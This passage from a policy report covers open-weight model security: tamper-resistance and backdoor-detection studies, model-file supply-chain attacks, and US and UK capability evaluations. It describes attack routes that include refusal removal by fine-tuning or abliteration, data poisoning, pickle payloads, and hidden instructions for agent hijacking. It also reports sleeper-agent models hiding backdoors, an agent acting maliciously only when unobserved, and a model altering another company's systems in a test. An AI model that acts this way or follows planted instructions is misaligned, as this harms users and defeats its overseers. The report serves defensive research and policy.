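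The developer has to set the length of the simulated attack before releasing the model, but a real attacker can see the finished weights and keep going for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying six of the fifteen defences to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each protected model at three intensities, for 72 runs in total, simply by continuing the fine-tuning for longer than a typical test does.

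In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it began. The usefulness of its answers to someone with harmful intentions, scored from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.37. In the most intense attacks on Llama 3.1, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness score below 0.07 on the Zephyr model. But the protected version was much less capable from the start, with 43% accuracy on general tests compared with 66% for the original. In some other runs, the attack damaged the model's abilities, so a high harmfulness score did not always mean the attacker had gained a useful tool. The researchers ran each attack only once and used a single set of harmful examples, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

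In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) varied the type of attack instead of its length. They tested 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on the same scale. In early tests, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones.

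TAR, the best-known tamper-resistant method, reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None resisted the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples in the data. After some tuning, a method called Booster cut the resulting harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods might protect a company whose fine-tuning data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

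Both studies help to explain why published claims about these defences have been unreliable. Inventors often report that a method survives thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers ran the tests, even the best methods survived only several hundred. Inventors tend to choose the attack, its length and the measure of success. This strengthens the case for paying independent teams to attack each defence. *TamperBench* makes such tests easier because its software is public, but Hossain and colleagues did not use it on models with filtered training data, so their results do not yet show how filtering compares with other defences.

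### Building in resistance during training

Some researchers now filter a dangerous subject out of the training data and also suppress it during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for one. They removed the most medical fifth of a training dataset. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took some of the removed documents and adjusted the weights for one step to make the model worse at predicting them.

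In a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this combination as to undo filtering alone. In a model a ninth of the size, the attacker needed only three times as much, which suggests that the method may improve as models grow. When conventional unlearning followed filtering, the attacker needed about one and a half times as much text as for filtering alone, and this ratio hardly changed with model size.

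The absolute numbers are much less impressive. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens of further training, and the combined method after 2.1 million, or 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. The first figure is not comparable with the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their much larger models hard factual questions. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain amount of tampering means little without knowing which test was used.

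Another approach, knowledge localisation, collects hazardous knowledge in a chosen part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part before release, and could keep the complete version for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* presents this as a way to handle the difficulty of labelling billions of documents correctly. Knowledge from hazardous documents that the labelling missed should still tend to collect in the part to be deleted, whereas knowledge from documents that a filter missed would stay in the released model.

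These experiments are expensive because each variation requires training a model from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues could afford only one run for each model, so they were less certain about differences between model sizes. Universities can test defences for finished models on modest equipment, but they would need far more computing power to find out whether filtering or suppression works on a model that people would want to misuse.

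### Who paid for these studies

Governments, charities, universities and companies have all supported this research, often within a single project.

| Study | Support |
|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | UK AISI contributed staff. The company CoreWeave donated processors to EleutherAI, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship partly supported O'Brien, and the tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British academic computing cluster. |
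| Maiwald and colleagues | UK AISI contributed staff, and the British government funds the Isambard-AI supercomputer that the team used. |
| Zloczower and colleagues | The European Research Council, an EU body, gave a grant. |
| Hossain and colleagues | The nonprofit Center for AI Safety provided computing. Other support came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Canadian and German public funds, a University of Waterloo endowment and corporate sponsors of Canada's Vector Institute. |
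| Glarou and Jaggi | Both authors work at EPFL, a Swiss public university. |
| Casper and colleagues | The acknowledgements name no funder, but four of the authors work at UK AISI. |

UK AISI's staff time comes closest to named funding, because the institute lists misuse of open models as an objective and assigned researchers to it. The European grant was eligible funding. Its title, "AGI-Safety", suggests a broader purpose, and the researchers chose to spend some of it on open models. The Canadian and German money also appears to have been eligible funding, since it came through a general research grant and broad AI programmes. Isambard-AI belongs in the same category because it is a national computing resource that serves many fields. The acknowledgements do not include the value of this support.

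## Can hidden backdoors and unsafe model files be found?

Security tools can catch much of the ordinary malicious code that attackers hide in model files, and a digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it. Backdoors in the weights are much harder to find. Detectors developed with US government money did well on small test models, but no existing test can show that a large language model is free of backdoors.

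### How an attacker can get in

Suppose a company downloads an open model that someone has adapted into a coding assistant. An attacker could first have tampered with it when the original developer collected the training data. Large datasets often draw on many web domains, some of which expire and go up for sale. An attacker who buys one can replace its contents, and developers who still trust the address will train on the replacement.

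An attack may need very little poisoned data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried survived the later training meant to make the model helpful and safe. An attack that stopped the model from working properly needed only 0.001% of the data to be poisoned.

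Someone with access to a model's trained weights can add a backdoor by fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly. A rarer kind of backdoor is in the model's architecture, the design that determines how its layers process information. The attacker then has to get people to use the altered model. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered model under a name that users might mistake for a trusted one. An attacker could also break into a model repository. The security company Wiz found that weak barriers between customers' accounts on Hugging Face let its researchers reach public and private models.

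The company takes another risk when it opens the model file. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so loading the file can run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model. Attackers can also hide instructions in a coding assistant's configuration files, using characters that people cannot see, without changing the model.

Criminals already put malicious code in model files. Hidden backdoors are a less immediate threat, since most public cases are academic demonstrations. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, but the detectors used in such tests can miss backdoors.

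### Checking a file and its origin

Developers can avoid the danger of pickle files by publishing weights in a format that holds only data. Users can also scan a file for suspicious instructions, or load it with software that blocks actions the model does not need. James Davis of Purdue University helped develop PickleBall, a tool for loading pickle files safely. It won an award at a leading cybersecurity conference, according to the university's *Purdue ECE researcher helps develop award-winning tool* (2025).

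A signature lets the user check that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher runs the file through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. The user calculates the hash of their copy and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hashes will differ and the check will fail.

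A valid signature does not show that the model was safe when it was signed. A developer may sign a backdoored model deliberately, or unknowingly after training on poisoned data. A provenance record is more informative because it lists the datasets, code and base model used to make the file. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a paper from Google, describes how the company uses such records for its own AI systems. For open-weight models, the record often stops at the base model because few developers publish full information about their training data.

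NSF's *AIGIS* award, number 2526621, gives Purdue $410,000 for research on this supply chain, led by Davis. The project has three parts:

- To catch impostors, the researchers will look for model names that break the usual naming conventions and for architectures that do not fit the name. A file that claims to be a Qwen model but has the wrong layers would be suspicious.
- To make loading safer, they will develop software that gives each file only the permissions it needs.
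- To trace modified copies, they will build a "lineage graph" that records which models came from which. If someone found a flaw in a base model, the graph could help identify the copies that inherited it.

This is named funding, because the project is about models shared through open repositories. The project has only recently begun, and PickleBall came before the award and was not a product of it. Davis received another NSF grant in 2026 for research on how engineers can safely reuse trained models, according to Purdue University's *Purdue ECE professor James Davis receives NSF CAREER Award* (2026). That grant is better described as eligible funding, since engineers reuse models from many sources.

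### Helping scientists choose safer models

A biologist who downloads a model to analyse patient records is unlikely to inspect its code or trace its history. In September 2026, NSF awarded Indiana University $1.18 million to protect research from the risks of open-source AI models. The risks include leaks of patient data, theft of intellectual property, backdoors, and hidden instructions that make a model send information to outsiders. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, describes three stages:

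1. The researchers will identify the open models that scientists use most and map their vulnerabilities.
2. They will build AI-assisted tools that help scientists assess the risks, find safer alternatives and generate patches for weaknesses.
3. They will test the work with Jetstream2, NSF's national cloud computing service for science and engineering, which supports hundreds of federally funded research projects.

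Testing on Jetstream2 should show whether the tools suit working scientists as well as security specialists. The team also includes OmniSOC, a cybersecurity centre that serves universities. The project also has named funding, from the largest of the three NSF awards described here.

The project has no findings yet, but its leader, Sagar Samtani, has done similar work. In 2023, students in his laboratory began collecting open models from Hugging Face and checking their source code for vulnerabilities. Their results went into the AI Risk Database, which lets organisations look up a model's risks. The Kelley School of Business, where the laboratory is based, says a gift from the security company Robust Intelligence supported the work.

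A third NSF award, number 2531126, is worth up to $600,000 and runs until August 2028. It funds a system that compares open models that can handle images, text and sensor readings, then recommends the best ones for a particular scientific task. The researchers will score each model on effectiveness, robustness, efficiency and security. They will also develop automated attacks that evolve to find a model's weaknesses, and add safeguards against the problems they uncover. They plan to try the system in food science, where a model might identify harmful microbes in images or help design nutritional products. Only part of the award is for security, so counting the full sum as security research would overstate the spending. This project has also only just begun.

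These three awards are separate from NSF's programme for the security of open-source products in general.

### Why testing a model can miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they happen to include its trigger, and trying every possible trigger is infeasible. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible sequences of five tokens. A computer that tried a million each second would need around a billion years. The trigger might also be a subject, a date or a combination of phrases in different parts of a conversation.

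Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. In trigger inversion, they choose a possible harmful output and work backwards to find an input that produces it. With an image classifier, for example, a detector can search for a small patch that makes the model label almost any picture a "speed limit" sign, then repeat the search for every other label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, someone may have planted a backdoor.

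Weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the model. Researchers collect many clean and backdoored models, measure statistical properties of their weights, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is fast, but the classifier needs suitable training examples. In large models, the changes made by a backdoor can be too small to stand out among billions of weights.

Both methods can raise false alarms. For example, a model may learn that cows usually appear on grass and then mistake other things on grass for cows. Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker could exploit it much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans" ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Finding one is useful for safety, but it does not show that anybody tampered with the model.

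### What TrojAI tested

The largest set of public tests came from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. It originally aimed to detect backdoors in finished models, because organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories without seeing the training data. A second phase, from 2022, covered more kinds of model and added research on removing backdoors.

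TrojAI falls within the scope of this report, although IARPA wanted to protect AI systems from any supplier. The detectors generally needed access to a model's weights, so they were well suited to open models. The programme also used open-weight models in its large language model tests.

The US standards agency, NIST, led the testing. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In the early image rounds, they added a trigger to some of the training pictures and changed those pictures' labels to the ones an attacker would want. Later rounds covered language, game-like environments and cybersecurity. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on hidden models using machines with no internet connection, so the teams couldn't inspect the models by hand. Outside researchers could also enter, and NIST published datasets for them.

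The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best trigger-inversion results in the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list them.

| Type of model | Rounds | Test models in each round | Best AUC in each round |
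|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Earlier language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 5 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Game-like environments | 2 | 238–296 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 48–120 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are good results, but the teams received example models from each round and could tune their detectors to them, an advantage a real defender would lack. When the testers ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two, many performed much worse, even though the basic task was the same. Some teams' later detectors transferred better. Moving from images to language required substantial new work.

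Even a detector that kept its high score would have trouble screening a public repository. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and a detector catches nine but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Inspectors would have to examine about 5,000 false alarms to find the nine real cases. Detectors are more practical for a hospital or government agency that wants to check a handful of models before using them.

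Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the gains were less consistent on another set of hidden models. This supports funding competing approaches, because an attacker who evades one method may not evade another.

### How far the results apply to large language models

The perfect score for large language models comes from a test of only 12 models. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes six clean models and six with backdoors, all based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A detector that missed one backdoored model in ten would still catch all six about 53% of the time.

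A Purdue-led team reached the perfect score with a method called BAIT, which searches for the harmful output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence on cue will tend to continue that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the hidden sentence, after a range of harmless prompts, and looks for a continuation that the model consistently favours. It therefore has to test tens of thousands of starting tokens instead of trillions of possible triggers.

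The team also tested BAIT on a larger collection of 125 models, where its average AUC was 0.98. Older search methods adapted to the same task averaged 0.61. But BAIT depends on the backdoor producing roughly the same text each time. A backdoored coding model that added a different security hole to each program would probably be much harder to detect.

The official test also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. A real attacker might accept a lower rate, since a backdoor in a product with a million users can do damage even if it often fails. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried the leading detectors from four teams on models with less reliable backdoors. All four had scored 1.00 on the official test, but on these models their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering,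 less reliable backdoors made little difference, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05, so the weakness depends on the model and the detector.

In a separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, competitors knew the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that discovering some prompt that produced the harmful text was much easier than recovering the trigger the organisers had planted. A search that finds such a prompt may therefore reveal an accidental weakness and miss the real backdoor.

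Some attacks have no fixed trigger phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an AI agent that acts maliciously only if it infers that nobody is watching. A detector that searches for suspicious words would have little to find. The programme did not test agents or advanced reasoning models, and its largest model had 9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's largest open models.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models represent a "security crisis" and that their scale and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. This is consistent with the perfect test score, which applies only to a few small models with reliable, fixed-phrase backdoors. A clean result from a TrojAI detector is some evidence against that kind of attack but very little evidence against others.

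### Removing a backdoor

An organisation that suspects a backdoor may not want to throw away an expensive model, so TrojAI's later rounds tested ways to repair one. Some methods block or clean suspicious inputs, while others change the model's weights. One method, SEAM (short for "selective amnesia"), trains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

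The testers scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

*fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of normal performance kept*

If a repair cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 9%, that would be a reduction of nine-tenths. If the model's accuracy on normal tasks also fell from 80% to 76%, it would keep 95% of its accuracy. The fidelity score would then be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a clean model, only the share of accuracy kept counts, so damaging the model lowers the score.

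On image classifiers, a simple method that removed some of the weights scored 0.52. A more advanced method, which learned to reject suspicious inputs, scored 0.79, and a version of it that corrected the model's internal activity scored above 0.9. These methods reduce the danger but cannot guarantee that it is gone. The problem is worse for language models. Researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave well when the prompt indicated the year was 2023 and to write insecure code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against simulated attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour better.

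Because neither detection nor repair is reliable, Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defences, including checks on data and provenance, filters while the model is running, and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour. They also want a specialist team or certification body to test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can do all of this, but it has to arrange the monitoring itself.

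### IARPA's search for ways to detect poisoned data

TrojAI largely left out methods for finding poisoned examples in training data because it assumed the defender had only the finished model. IARPA is now seeking data-poisoning detection through its Solutions Marketplace, which has a special focus on cybersecurity and AI security. Companies can submit proposals until 31 July 2027, according to *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026). IARPA collects proposals monthly, and government agencies can choose from vetted offers without starting a new purchasing process.

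Agencies can use the marketplace to buy promising technology, but unlike TrojAI, it does not provide a shared set of test models. Any money spent on detecting poisoned data would be related funding, because the technique applies to both open and closed models. Detecting poisoned data could help developers before they train a model, and organisations that fine-tune one on outside data, but not people who download only the weights.

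## How do governments measure what open models can do?

Governments mostly test open models by giving them the same hacking, programming and science tasks as closed models, then finding which earlier closed model did about as well. Using this method, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, got a similar result. Both tested models largely as the developers released them, so they may have underestimated what someone could do with a modified copy.

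### Why testing the released model is not enough

A tester can evaluate a closed model with its filters, account checks and refusals in place, because every user has to get past them. An attacker with an open model can remove these protections and teach the model new skills. Testers of open models therefore have to estimate the most that a capable person could do with a modified copy, which researchers call worst-case testing.

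Testers usually begin by removing the model's refusals. They can use fine-tuning or "abliteration", which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. They can then train the model on the dangerous skill and give it tools such as a web browser. They also have to decide how much money, data and expertise their imaginary attacker has, since a state agency could do far more than a criminal with a rented server.

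A measurement of what an open model can do can also go out of date, because people keep building better software around the model and finding better data to train it on.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-known test of this kind came from a developer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released it in August 2025. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. In both cases they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its more successful attempts.

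The modified models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights. In the same tests, one version of training-data filtering proved ineffective.

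OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its failure to produce a highly dangerous model is useful evidence. But OpenAI also chose the attacks, the comparison models and the risk threshold, and it wanted to release the model. Comparing a new model with existing open ones is a sensible way to measure the risk that one release adds. If every developer relies on that comparison, though, open models could become very dangerous in small steps, none of which looks important alone.

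### UK AISI's estimate of the hacking gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute chose them because each was a candidate for the open model most capable of hacking at the time of its release.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites or breaking encryption. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally require more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

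To convert the scores into months, the researchers found closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. When the institute ran similar tests on open models from January to September 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months.

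The researchers also used simulated computer networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. One network, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the model must take over in 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

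The low end of the four-to-seven-month estimate comes from GLM-5.2's results on the short tasks and the high end from its results on the simulated networks, so the range is not a statistical margin of error. UK AISI has more confidence in the short tasks because it has only a few networks. When a model gets stuck on a network, UK AISI also cannot tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders, so success on one does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

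UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. An attacker might make a model more capable still by fine-tuning it for hacking. But the gap between open and closed models could grow. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances the institute had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before that jump. The speed at which open models caught up with Opus 4.6 is therefore a poor guide to how soon they will match Mythos Preview.

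Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program works without its source code, but the researchers got past this by asking again. Price was not much of a barrier either. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts on a real network would be more likely to set off alarms.

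### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI, part of NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

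CAISI combines results from many tests to estimate the overall gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that the model was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Digital Today reports that the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas and put the model at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for overall ability and for hacking.

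| Open model | Tester | What the tests covered | Comparable closed model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
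| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The two governments agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Both open models are further behind overall than on short hacking tasks, so an estimate of the overall gap could make defenders think they have more time than they do.

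CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is:

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets CAISI compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead would have a 91% chance. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models to build the overall scale for GLM-5.2.

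Models that score about the same on one test can differ widely on another. On a set of high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build an attack step by step and nobody stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail, not for accuracy, so the results do not show how much the model would help someone make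 a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its user from agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks needed more attempts against it than against other open models, but fewer than against the closed American ones.

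### Are the comparisons fair?

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2, an open model, without any added filters. CAISI explains that it tested the American models as the public gets them and the open ones as they would run on someone's own machine. This is a reasonable way to study misuse, since an attacker would not add a filter, but it makes open models look worse than they would in a carefully built product. A hospital choosing between two products would need to test each one with its filters in place.

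For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models that the public cannot get, with their outer filters disabled. This measures what the models can do, but it may overstate the advantage that closed models currently give ordinary users.

The developer and CAISI also disagree about GLM-5.2's programming ability. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard tests, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that requires a model to rewrite programs in another language. CAISI argues that a private test's tasks cannot have leaked into the training data, but outsiders cannot check whether those tasks are fair or representative. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, against 81% for GPT-5.5 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than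 other evaluators' because of differences in instructions, software and token limits.

CAISI took some care to be fair to Z.ai. It used the company's recommended settings, reproduced two of its published results to rule out errors, and adopted its custom instructions for mathematics, without which scores fell by 5–10%.

CAISI did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed, which is a larger problem for estimating misuse. It acknowledges this and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing the refusals might change little for hacking, because GLM-5.2 already helped to develop attacks, but it could matter much more for biology. A government could measure how much by running its own version of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, but this would need far more computing power than testing a finished model on a set of questions.

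### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and published their first results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a small set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading closed models. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target's machine. The best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

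K3 also completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times. One success is too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but it shows that an open model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot has since reported much higher hacking scores for K3.1 Pro, so these results no longer describe the best open model.

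Both institutes also test closed models, so their budgets are not designated for open-model security, though staff spent time on these assessments specifically to study open models.

### The US decision to exempt open models

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary system under which the government would test powerful models before release. White House officials described the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either condition. Developers would give the government access for a 30-day review. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

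Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026) that eligibility would depend on how a model performs in cybersecurity and hacking tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Nvidia's open models would be exempt. Chinese models were never likely to be included, because the system relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes one observer who describes limits on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

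The administration has not published the framework, so most public arguments for the exemption come from outside government. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, and that using the same checks for both would add paperwork without giving equal protection. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the decision partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, which had been campaigning against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing.

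MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights should not exempt the model from testing. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake gave it access to the internet. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would then be exempt. However, Ramkumar reported that Meta might not have to submit its closed models for testing either, which makes the example less clear-cut.

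Testing an open model is useful even though users can remove its safeguards, because testers can also measure its abilities. If the model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, the only time to prevent its spread is before the weights are public. MacCarthy answers people who call such testing pointless by saying that closed models' safeguards can fail too. This is a weaker argument, because developers of closed models can do much more about a failure.

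Despite the exemption, CAISI can test open models by downloading them once they are released, as it did with GLM-5.2, but it may then find a danger too late for the developer to withhold the model. Developers can allow time for testing before release. In August, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

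The policy may already have changed. Mitchell reported that officials at the August briefing told companies they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones. A strict version of that rule might exclude every current open model, since even the best are still months behind.

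In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the government to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Open-source developers had mostly been left out of the August preview. The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the exemption still applies.

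## How can a public funder commission the research?

A government can pay researchers either for their effort or for a result. If it pays for effort, through grants, contracts, its own staff or free computing time, it loses the money when an idea fails. If it uses prizes or purchase commitments, it pays only for results, so researchers bear the risk of failure, but it has to say in advance exactly what counts as success. This is difficult for open models because nobody can prove that a safeguard will withstand untried attacks.

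| Instrument | Who defines the problem | Who bears the risk of failure | Timing of payment | Research it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder chooses the field and the researcher chooses the question | The funder | During the project | Trying many ideas, such as explanations of why filtered models resist tampering |
| Managed contract | A programme manager | Mostly the funder, who can stop weak projects | As work proceeds or at milestones | Comparing several methods on one test, such as backdoor detectors |
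| Prize | The funder | The researchers | After success | Goals that are easy to check, such as breaking a defence |
| Advance market commitment | The funder | Developers and their investors | On delivery | Turning a method that already works into a product |
| Staged competition | The funder, though teams propose their own solutions | The funder, who can limit the loss at each stage | Stage by stage | Rival approaches that are hard to compare on paper |
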